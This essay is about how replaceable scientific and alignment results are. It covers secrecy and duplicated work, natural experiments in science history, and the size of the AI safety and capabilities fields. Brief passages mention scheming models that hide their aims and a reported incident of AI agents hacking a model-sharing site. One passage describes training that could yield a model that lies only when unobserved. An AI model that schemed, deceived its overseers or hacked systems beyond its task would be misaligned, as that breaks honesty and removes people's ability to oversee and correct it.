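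A field can make progress while its list of most-cited papers stays the same. Every year since 1982, the most-cited paper in molecular biology has been a 1976 paper describing a method for measuring how much protein is in a sample. Chu and Evans acknowledge that few people would call molecular biology stagnant over that period. Biologists can make new discoveries with an old assay and keep citing it. Progress may also happen in specialities much smaller than the subjects in the database.

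Adding researchers to a field makes it more likely that someone finds a given result, but if Chu and Evans are right, it also makes it less likely that others notice it. Mendel's laws had no effect until 35 years after he discovered them. In a very large field, someone else could soon find the same result and it could still go unused, so a researcher who gets people to take up a neglected result may be harder to replace than the one who found it.

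### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

Sudden arrivals and departures of researchers are better evidence than long trends, because the number of researchers changes while the state of knowledge barely does. But they still only show how a field's total output changes. Suppose a field produces 100 results a year, loses the people responsible for ten of them, and still produces 100. The remaining researchers might have found the same ten results or ten different ones. We could tell which only by comparing the content of the work.

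When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had specialised in some areas much more than others. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) compared, before and after 1992, Americans whose earlier work overlapped heavily with Soviet specialities and those whose work did not.

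The Americans who faced more Soviet competition became less productive. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. Clancy likewise notes that neither the total number of papers nor the citations to them changed much.

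Taken at face value, this implies an exponent close to zero. However, the number of university posts and journal pages could not grow quickly, and mathematicians without a post find it hard to continue their research. If two people apply for one job, hiring the newcomer displaces the other applicant even when their research has nothing in common. The study shows that researchers can crowd each other out of careers, but it is much weaker evidence that they were about to prove the same theorems.

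Some of the newcomers' knowledge was new to American mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet mathematician, was able to help because Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers also rose sharply once the two communities were in contact.

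Borjas and Doran give an example of an area that a large field had largely neglected. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that attracted the young Vladimir Arnold, who went on to start the field of symplectic topology. Clancy quotes Borjas and Doran as saying that Americans did far less work in these areas than the size of their mathematical community would have suggested, because they had no equivalent of Kolmogorov and Arnold. The United States had thousands of capable mathematicians, but too few of them worked in these areas to fill the gap.

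So in this case, different work replaced that of the displaced Americans, at least in volume. We don't know whether anyone later found the particular results they would have found. Clancy suggests that the total may have changed little because the most important Soviet ideas had already reached the West, or because Americans had discovered equivalents themselves. The shortage of academic jobs and journal pages is a third possible explanation, and the totals are consistent with all three.

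### When leading scientists die

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happens when a field loses a leading researcher. They identified 452 eminent US life scientists who died while still active in research, then tracked the small subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with those of similar scientists who were still alive.

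After a scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more on average. Many of them came from outside the subfield. They drew on a different body of earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

This pattern implies that a leading scientist's presence had been keeping others out, whether because they didn't want to challenge the leader's views or because the leader's allies controlled funding and journals. The effect of losing one person then includes the work of everyone who enters afterwards, and the field's total output may even rise. A model in which each researcher simply adds to the total can't produce this pattern.

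Here different work largely replaced the missing work. The newcomers relied on other literature, which is a reason to doubt that they found what the dead scientist would have found next. They may have answered better questions, but a subfield can flourish after its leader dies without anyone ever obtaining the results the leader left unfinished.

The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary researchers, whose absence would not open up a field in the same way. It also can't show what would have happened if the scientist had never entered the subfield, because the newcomers could build on discoveries the scientist made before dying.

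### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best scientists within months, while others lost nobody. Fabian Waldinger used this difference in several studies.

*Peer Effects in Science* (2012) examined the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts when colleagues in their departments were dismissed. If they had depended on those colleagues, their output should have fallen more in the departments with the greatest losses. The paper found no sign of this, even where the dismissed scientists had been outstanding. The remaining scientists did not become more productive either, as one might expect if they had been competing with their colleagues for the same discoveries. The simplest explanation is that most people in a department were working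 on different things.

The departments themselves did much worse. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the destruction of university buildings by Allied bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible decades later, partly because departments that had lost leading scientists later recruited weaker ones.

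German departments lost much of the missing work, but science as a whole often didn't, because many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and continued their research. The biochemist Hans Krebs lost his post at Freiburg in 1933 and worked out the citric acid cycle, a central step in how cells obtain energy, at Sheffield in 1937. His dismissal would therefore appear as a loss in a record of Freiburg's output but not in a list of the world's discoveries, even though nobody had replaced him.

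## Does secrecy cause more duplicated research?

Secrecy adds to duplicated research, but it can also reduce it. Hans Krebs published the citric acid cycle in 1937, so other biochemists could stop looking for it. If he had kept it secret, they would have kept looking, and one of them might have found it again. Secrecy can reduce duplication because groups that don't read each other's work learn different things, and after some years they may no longer be asking the same questions.

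### What rivals do while a result is secret

Suppose ten people are searching for a result, each with a discovery rate of 0.01 a year, and one of them finds it. If the finder publishes at once and the other nine stop, nobody duplicates the work. If the finder keeps it secret for two years, there is a 16% chance that one of the nine finds it again in that time. The nine also spend about 16 researcher-years on a solved problem. Five times out of six, this wasted work produces no second result, so a count of duplicate papers would not include it.

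Publishing a result stops rivals from finishing their own searches, but it doesn't change how replaceable the result was. Two fields with equally replaceable results can therefore have very different numbers of multiples if researchers in one wait longer before publishing.

Secrecy about failures also wastes effort. Suppose a problem has ten possible approaches, only one of which works, and a team needs a year to test each. Two teams that share their failures and divide up the approaches will find the right one after three years on average. If they keep their failures secret and each tests the approaches in a random order, the average is 3.85 years. If both test them in the same order, starting with the one that looks most promising, the average is 5.5 years, the same as for one team working alone.

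### Publishing patent applications earlier

A change in American patent law provides the best test of whether disclosure reduces duplication. The US patent office used to keep applications confidential until it granted a patent. For applications filed since 29 November 2000, the American Inventors Protection Act requires publication after 18 months, unless the inventor opts out. This brought publication forward by about two years, according to *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018).

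In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) counted how often examiners cited a patent as grounds for rejecting claims in later applications. If inventors read published applications and avoid what others have claimed, patents filed just after the change should block fewer later claims than patents filed just before it.

The main comparison covered 17,382 patents filed within a month of the change, all by inventors who had not sought protection abroad. Those filed after it blocked 10–13% fewer claims in the American records and 5–10% fewer in the European ones. A second comparison, between the American and European versions of the same invention, gave a fall of about 7%. A third used patents with foreign protection as a control group and gave 3–4.5%, which is probably too low because the law seems to have affected the control group as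 well. (The paper's overall range is 2.9–14.3%, but the upper figure is a logarithmic coefficient that converts to 13.3%.)

The European figures are the better guide because the American data on rejections begin in March 2008, more than seven years after the inventors in the main comparison filed. By then, most of their patents would have been public for years under either rule.

Blocked claims could have become less common without any drop in duplicated research. Some inventors may have done the same work as before, found the earlier application, and left the conflicting claims out of their own applications. Lück and colleagues accept that this is possible. If so, the law saved only the time that inventors, lawyers and examiners would have spent on those claims. They saw no fall in research spending or in the number of patents.

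Even by the highest estimate, more than 85% of the conflicts remained after the law removed about two years of secrecy. Some inventors had probably started before the 18 months ended, and others may not read patent applications. So secrecy of this length seems to explain only a modest part of the overlap between inventors.

About 15% of the applicants who could opt out of early publication did so. Their patents blocked more later claims than average, probably because firms kept their most important inventions secret. When Lück and colleagues matched these patents with similar ones from before the law, they found no significant difference. A simple comparison of secret and published inventions would therefore exaggerate the effect of secrecy, because inventors tend to hide the results that many other people want.

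Other studies of disclosure have measured how quickly inventors learn from each other. Lück and colleagues cite *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (Baruffaldi and Simeth, 2020) as evidence that inventors cite a patent sooner and more often when the patent office publishes it earlier. They also cite Daniel Gross's study of American inventions that the government ordered kept secret during the Second World War, which found that secrecy delayed citations, at least for a time.

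### Close rivals collide and distant groups drift apart

Hegde and colleagues found that earlier publication made similar patents overlap less and distant but related patents overlap more. This is probably because close competitors moved away from areas others had already claimed, while people in neighbouring fields picked up ideas they would otherwise have missed. Secrecy should do the reverse, increasing overlap between close rivals and reducing it between distant groups.

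They also found that inventors filed more patents after the change, but the average patent was less original. One would expect both effects when more inventors draw on the same source.

The First World War cut researchers in Germany and its allies off from those in France, Britain and their allies, and a boycott of scientists from the defeated countries prolonged the break. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that after 1914 scientists cited less recent research from abroad. The titles of their papers also became less similar, as measured by a statistical method based on which words tend to appear together.

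This is reasonable evidence that the two sides' research diverged, but titles are a rough guide to results because two chemists can solve the same problem and describe it in different words. The war also gave scientists new work for their own governments, which could have changed their topics even if foreign journals had kept arriving. Soviet and American mathematicians were also separated for a long time, and their specialities differed greatly when the Soviet Union collapsed.

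Isolation made scientists less productive too. Those who had relied on the best foreign research published fewer papers in top journals than those who had relied on research from their own country, and less of their work was nominated for a Nobel Prize. The fall was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

Separation makes searches more independent but lowers each searcher's chance of success. In Nakajima's example of eight people and sixteen boxes, the group's chance of success rises from 66% to 83% if people stop copying, which they otherwise do half the time. But if separation also cut the accuracy of the clues from 20% to 10%, the group's chance would be only 57%. Separation helps this group only if the clues are still right at least 13% of the time.

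The effect of secrecy on duplication probably depends a great deal on how long it lasts. Rivals who attended the same conference last month know the same things and have many of the same plans, so a few months of secrecy will mostly lead them to repeat each other's work. Their research problems will diverge only after years of separation.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, anyone who wanted to send an encrypted message had to share a secret key with the recipient beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote a secret paper arguing that this was unnecessary. The recipient could give everyone a key for encrypting messages and keep a different, private key for decrypting them. Ellis had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two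 people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could listen to.

University researchers knew nothing of this. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea along with a key agreement method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found essentially the same encryption method as Cocks, now known as RSA. GCHQ did not release its papers until December 1997.

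The university researchers published the general idea nearly seven years after Ellis wrote his paper, and found RSA about three and a half years after Cocks did. They had no published solution to discourage or help them, so this is good evidence that other people would have found the results anyway.

GCHQ's earlier discovery did not give the public the method any sooner. If nobody at Stanford or MIT had worked on the problem, companies and private citizens would have had to wait until somebody else found the method or GCHQ released it. GCHQ did not disclose its discovery until twenty years after the method became public knowledge, so it might have waited even longer if secrecy had still been valuable.

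Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who wrote a message. GCHQ does not appear to have had this idea.

This case may not be typical. Historians can compare the two discoveries only because GCHQ eventually opened its files, and it had little reason to keep them closed once everyone knew the method. If an intelligence agency has found something that nobody outside has found since, the finding is probably still secret. Known cases therefore make secret results look easier to rediscover than they are.

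### Results that two AI laboratories both found

In 2026, AI laboratories began keeping mathematical results secret for days or weeks and then releasing them at almost the same time. One such result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

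OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), according to Stefan Szeider's note *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that an internal version of its Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI published, so the model cannot have taken the algorithm from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's release date does not show when its own model found the proof, so we can't tell which model found a refutation first.

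If Anthropic's model had never found its algorithm, the public would still have learned on 26 October that the hypothesis was false. Without the OpenAI model's algorithm, the public might have learned this a day later, or later still if OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to post. Either way, each laboratory's result looks highly replaceable by the other's.

The delay made no practical difference to anyone who wanted to solve 3-SAT. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. The delay did affect theorists, who for at least ten days could have been proving results that relied on a false assumption. Once the refutation was public, they changed direction quickly. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time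 Refutation* (2026), a post on two complexity theorists' blog.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that the permanent needs more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

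After a first look, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two proofs used similar techniques (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both compress the calculation and then use diagonalization, a way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed for a closely related question. The two laboratories' models thus seem to have approached the problem more like each other than like the people who had been working on it. Two such models may count as well under two independent searchers, though the proofs may also be similar because the problem has only one good solution.

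Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat stronger lower bound on the number of operations than OpenAI's. This is modest evidence that OpenAI did not adapt Anthropic's proof after seeing it that morning, since an adaptation would probably match the original bound.

Proofs released on the same day may have been found at different times. A laboratory with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to publish immediately when it sees a rival publish. Two discoveries made weeks apart will then look simultaneous, as Darwin's and Wallace's did at the Linnean Society.

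Laboratories sometimes hold results for weeks. On the night of 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems (Fortnow 2026, *Open No More*). Some file names include the date 23 September. If five people had been working full-time on each problem, they would have lost about 66 years of work in total during a thirteen-day delay.

Fortnow adds that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, which implies more than 3,300 failures. Knowing which problems it failed on, and what it tried, could keep other laboratories from repeating the same failed searches and help mathematicians choose problems that AI is less likely to solve next month.

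### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had used 10,000 AI agents to solve a famous problem about these equations, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* (2026). The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time.

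The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working together on the same approach but had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about their work. OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins, as Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

Knowing whether anyone at OpenAI saw the unpublished work would not be enough to settle whether the proof was independent. A laboratory that hears only that somebody is close to solving a problem might attempt it that month because of the rumour, and its proof would then be independent in content but not in timing. Much the same was true of the organizations that could have built a transistor once they knew it was possible.

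Rumours matter more when searches are fast. If a human team needs two years to prove a theorem, hearing a rumour a week before a rival publishes makes almost no difference. OpenAI's agents found their proof in 88 hours, so a rumour could prompt a search that finishes before the original team has written up its work.

It is disputed whether news of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted OpenAI's search. If it did, we can learn little from OpenAI's proof about when OpenAI would have found the result without them. If OpenAI had started for its own reasons, the proof is strong evidence that the result would have been found anyway within days.

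It seems that someone else would have found OpenAI's result too. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger result that the speed can become infinite even with no outside force. But they could have read OpenAI's proof by then, so this isn't clear evidence either.

Laboratories could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing a cryptographic hash of each proof when they find it. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but anyone can use it later to check that the file has not changed. The hash would date the discovery, much as a confidential deposit does in the Protein Data Bank, but it could not show what the discoverers had heard beforehand.

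### Safety research inside companies

AI companies also withhold research that bears on safety, and outsiders can't count how much. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Safety methods that also improve a product could easily fall under this rule, though it was not specific to safety research. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw text in which the model reasons before answering, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

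The effect of secrecy on outside researchers depends on whether they can do the same work. If they can study a problem using models that anyone can download, secrecy will lead them to repeat what a company has already done. Suppose a company finds that a promising way of detecting deception in AI models doesn't work, and publishes nothing. If ten outside teams each spend three months reaching the same conclusion, they lose two and a half team-years that a two-page note might have saved, which is a serious loss in a field as small as AI safety.

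If the work requires a company's unreleased models or training records, outsiders can't repeat it, so there will be less duplication. Only the few other companies with comparable systems could find the same result. If they also keep their results secret, several may find the same flaw, and public records would show no duplication even though there could be a lot of it.

If a company replaces its AI models twice a year, a safety result that it withholds for six months may reach other researchers only after the model it concerns is out of use. The result may still apply to later models, but it comes too late to warn people who relied on the earlier one.

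Secrecy also changes how much an outside researcher can contribute by finding a result that a company already has. If a company has secretly developed a better way to test whether its models are safe, an outsider who finds the same method adds little to that company's safety. But other companies and regulators don't have the method, and the outsider's work gets it to them sooner. The time saved is how long they would otherwise have waited for the first company to publish it or for somebody else to find it, whichever came first.

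## How many capabilities researchers count as possible discoverers of alignment results?

Many employees outside an AI company's safety team work on the same models as the safety team, so a capabilities researcher might find an alignment result that safety researchers missed. The chance of this depends partly on how many capabilities researchers there are, but much more on how many of them would ever have worked on the problem.

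### Counting the two fields

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are based on estimates of the staff at each listed safety organisation. The technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010, and at that rate would number nearly 800 by the end of 2026.

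The lists miss people who study safety at places that don't call themselves safety organisations, especially universities and Chinese institutes. Some of the staff estimates are too low. The technical list has ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at 18. Other estimates are too high. The non-technical list has 25 people at a Cambridge institute, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The lists also leave out trainees. Fellowships in AI safety were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of jobs on the technical list, though most fellowships are short and many fellows will end up doing something else.

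There is no similar list for capabilities research, so we have to rely on counts of people who publish. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the 5,823 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, had 25,677 authors. This count includes some safety researchers. It leaves out people at companies who don't publish and most of those who submitted papers, since NeurIPS (2025) accepted only about a quarter of its 21,575 submissions.

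Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much broader count, which covers authors and inventors of AI research, data and models. It finds 220,520 in the United States in 2025, and the figures for the 21 countries listed add up to about 523,000. The list omits China, where 41% of the NeurIPS authors in Carnegie's sample work. Many of the 523,000 specialise in fields such as medical AI or computer hardware, and few of those are likely to work on alignment.

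Company headcounts are also hard to use, because most employees are not researchers. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, and Google DeepMind had more, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Open roles reflect planned hiring, so the share of researchers among existing staff may be higher. At 12%, a company with 5,000 employees would have 600 researchers, as many as the whole technical safety field had in 2025.

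Suppose there are 60,000 capabilities researchers, or a hundred for every technical safety researcher. That is more than the number of authors at one conference, but far fewer than the number of people who have published or invented something in AI. None of these figures include the AI agents that now do some of the research.

### How much one capabilities researcher counts

Let S be the number of safety researchers, C the number of capabilities researchers, and w the number of safety researchers that one capabilities researcher is worth when it comes to finding a given result. The effective size of the field for that result is

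S + wC.

The weight w is the average capabilities researcher's discovery rate for the result, divided by the average safety researcher's. It is the product of three factors, which are attention, skill and reward. Suppose that one capabilities researcher in five has noticed the problem. Those who have noticed it achieve half as much per hour as safety researchers and, because of the rewards, spend a tenth as much time on it. Then w is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. Because the factors multiply, w is tiny if any one of them is tiny. Even sixty thousand excellent engineers add almost nothing if they have never heard of the problem, unless one of them comes across the answer while looking for something else.

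The table below assumes 600 safety researchers, each with a discovery rate of 0.0002 a year for the result. Without capabilities researchers, they would take about eight years on average to find it.

| w | Capabilities researchers are worth | Effective field | Chance that someone else finds the result within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 660 | 23% |
| 1% | 600 | 1,200 | 38% |
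| 10% | 6,000 | 6,600 | 93% |

Giving each capabilities researcher a weight of 0.1% enlarges the field by a tenth, 1% doubles it, and 10% makes it eleven times as large. Nobody has measured the right weight, so the same result can look hard to replace or almost certain to be found anyway, depending on the weight chosen.

A better headcount would be of limited help because the average w depends on who is counted. Counting every AI author and inventor, instead of only the authors at one conference, makes C about twenty times as large. But if most of the added people would never work on alignment, the average w falls by nearly the same factor, and wC hardly changes.

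The figure of 600 is also too large for most problems, because safety researchers specialise. One neglected specialism is AI control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm. The 2025 list has only 11 full-time staff at organisations whose main subject is control. Other organisations work on it too, so suppose there are 30 specialists in all. Even if a capabilities researcher counts as 0.1% of a specialist, 60,000 of them add the equivalent of 60 specialists and triple the effective field. The specialists make up most of the effective field only if w is below 0.05%. So a low w does not by itself make a result in a small specialism hard to replace.

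But capabilities researchers may all try much the same thing. If the 6,000 in the last row of the table copied a shared approach 90% of the time, they would make only about 600 independent searches. The field would then double instead of becoming eleven times as large.

Anyone unsure about w should average the resulting chances of discovery rather than the weights. If weights of 0.1% and 10% seem equally likely, their midpoint of about 5% gives a 77% chance that someone else finds the result within two years, but the average of the table's chances for 0.1% and 10% is 58%.

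### Who writes safety papers

Conference papers are the best evidence of how much attention other researchers pay to safety. A 2026 study used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The safety share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

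Most of this growth came from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of those known to work on safety. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had such a link. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the other 804 papers probably came mainly from universities and other companies.

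Some of the people who wrote those 804 papers are probably full-time safety researchers whom the lists of organisations missed, which would make S larger than 600. Others may mostly work on other subjects and have written one safety paper, which would make w larger. We could separate the two groups by looking at what else they publish, but the classification does not do this.

NeurIPS papers have about 4.4 authors each, and at that ratio the 804 papers would have about 3,500 authors. If each spent a fifth of the year on safety, they would equal about 700 full-time researchers, slightly more than the 600 on the list. Dividing by 60,000 capabilities researchers gives a rough w of about 1%, averaged over all safety topics. The one-fifth is a guess, and the true figure could easily be half or twice as large.

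### What abstracts can and cannot show

Classifying papers by their abstracts can mislead, because authors may mention safety because it is topical, or leave it out of a paper that turns out to matter for safety. The classification also doesn't measure how much a paper would reduce any serious risk. Its creators considered adding such a score, but found that language models judged this poorly and that human judges sometimes contradicted each other. The search for links to safety organisations covered only each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgments, and missed roughly a tenth of affiliations.

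The field's boundary also depends on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety broadly, including robustness and explainability. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, put most such work in a separate category and counted as safety only research on highly capable systems and the risks of misuse, misalignment or catastrophe. Under this narrower definition, safety made up 0.5% of the papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. The three-conference classification gives 0.7% and 6.1% for the same years.

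This agreement may partly reflect shared methods, because both classifications used language models from the same company, DeepSeek, and relied on titles and abstracts. In Silva's study, the first pass found 3,172 possible safety papers. The second assessed how central safety was to each one and removed 990, nearly a third. When a model from another company repeated the second pass on a sample that also included ethics papers, its decisions matched the original model's 85% of the time. But most papers passed, so the two models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A human reviewed the disputed cases and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 decisions.

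Such labelling errors are much too small to explain the sharp rise in safety papers. Counts for small topics are less reliable, because a few dozen mistaken labels could double them. Counting conference papers also leaves out the preprints, workshop papers and blog posts in which a good deal of safety research appears.

### Which problems attract other researchers

Even if w averages 1%, it could vary widely between problems. The table gives the number of papers on each topic in the three-conference classification. The last column is a judgement based on who else has a reason to want the result.

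| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Who else wants the result | Likely w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 657 | Academics, and developers who want to find faults | Medium |
| Adversarial robustness and red-teaming (resisting and finding attacks) | 584 | Any company with a public chatbot | High |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 457 | Any company that sells a model | High |
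| Safeguards (blocking harmful requests and answers) | 199 | Companies worried about scandal or lawsuits | High |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people find hard to check) | 164 | Companies training models on difficult tasks | Medium, probably rising |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Leading AI companies and governments | Medium |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Few people until it harms a customer | Low |
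| Agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose) | 27 | A few mathematicians and philosophers | Very low |
| AI control | 9 | Companies that let AI agents work unsupervised | Low, probably rising |

Instruction following and jailbreaks are the clearest cases of a high w. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Customers quickly notice when a chatbot ignores instructions, and if it is easy to jailbreak, someone will post the results online. Fixing either problem takes much the same skills as other model training. Attention, skill and reward are all high, so a w of 10% or more is plausible.

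Problems with a clear score probably attract more capabilities researchers too. Machine-learning researchers are used to raising benchmark scores, so they can easily take up a safety problem that has a good benchmark. Most of them have little reason to start on a problem when nobody yet knows how to measure success. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only about 1% on studies of people. Conferences may prefer papers with scores, which would make such work a larger share of published papers than of all the research being done.

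Companies have some use for interpretability, but academic interest may explain more of its popularity. A doctoral student can study it using a model that anyone can download. On the 2025 list, organisations that specialise in interpretability have about 11 times as many staff as those that specialise in control (122 compared with 11), but interpretability has 73 times as many conference papers, as we would expect if many more people outside the safety organisations worked on it than on control. The comparison exaggerates the difference because control is a newer topic and its specialists publish much of their work elsewhere.

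Papers are a poor guide to interest in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with tasks such as making a biological weapon. Leading AI companies have to run these tests because their own policies tie safeguards to the results. They usually publish the results in reports that accompany their models rather than at conferences.

The case for a low w is strongest when a failure is not yet visible. A model that is good at scheming, which means hiding its real aims while pursuing them, looks much like one that behaves well, so customers have nothing to complain about. Agent foundations also offers little commercial reward, and it requires different skills because the work is closer to mathematics and philosophy than to engineering. For agent foundations, w could well be below 0.1%.

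Silva counts only 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk among 2,182 safety papers (1.3%), compared with 101 of 2,328 (4.3%) in the three-conference classification. The second count includes papers from 2026, but differences in labelling probably explain part of the gap.

The weight w can also change quickly. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, soon after chatbots had become popular products. A researcher working on chatbot behaviour in 2020 had few rivals, but would have had many by 2024. If that researcher had missed a result, someone else would probably have found it by the mid-2020s. So even when w is close to zero today, if a problem is about to become commercially important, a researcher may solve it only a few years before someone else would have.

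### Does alignment have a buyer?

The optimistic view is that companies will solve alignment because they can't sell their products without it. An assistant that misunderstands instructions is a bad product, and an agent that lies about finishing a job is worse. As customers give AI systems longer and more valuable tasks, companies gain more from making those systems trustworthy. Companies also have the best models, far more computing power than universities, and large teams that know how to train them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, began as alignment research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful.

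If this is right, w is high for nearly every alignment result that matters, and safety researchers mostly do work sooner that companies would have done anyway. Companies may also start to work on problems that they now have no commercial reason to solve. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that the incident had attracted public attention. An incident like that gives a company a strong reason to find out why its agents did it and to prevent a repeat.

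The pessimistic view is that customers won't pay for the most important parts of alignment, because they can't observe what a model would do with more power or less supervision. A company that spends an extra year on these problems may therefore lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Companies also don't bear all the harm from the risks they take, since most victims of a catastrophe would be people who never bought the product.

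People inside the companies have described this pressure. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told NPR that we don't yet know how to control these systems safely, or whether anyone will solve the problem in time if companies keep racing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which discusses the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He writes that the company mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem and plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. This is one critic's reading, and a company that is selling shares has reasons to sound ordinary, but it suggests that Anthropic did not expect investors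 to place much value on safety work that requires such sacrifices.

Commercial incentives may also produce the wrong result. A company that finds its model lies to customers could find and remove the cause, or it could train the model until its tests no longer catch any lies. The second method might leave a model that lies only when nobody can check. If customers can't tell the resulting models apart, the cheaper one will sell just as well. If the company chose the second method, a safety researcher who found the cause would have a result that the company had not reached, even though both had worked on "deception".

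Product incentives don't reach most researchers directly. *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 to companies alone and only one to universities alone, but universities account for far more of the papers. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), researchers posted 33,061 AI preprints in 2024. Of the 23,341 whose authors' employers could be identified, 64% came from universities alone, 8% from companies alone, and 27% from both together. A university researcher can work on a problem that no customer cares about, but needs other academics to find it interesting. That helps to explain why interpretability has so many papers, and it offers some hope for other problems with no commercial demand.

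The disagreement depends largely on whether smaller, visible alignment failures will come before serious ones. If costly and embarrassing failures come first, companies will have both a reason and time to fix the problem. But if a capable model would behave well until it could do serious harm, companies won't lose customers over the problem beforehand. The paper counts show that most researchers avoid topics such as scheming and control, but they can't show that those topics matter most, because that depends on how future systems will fail.

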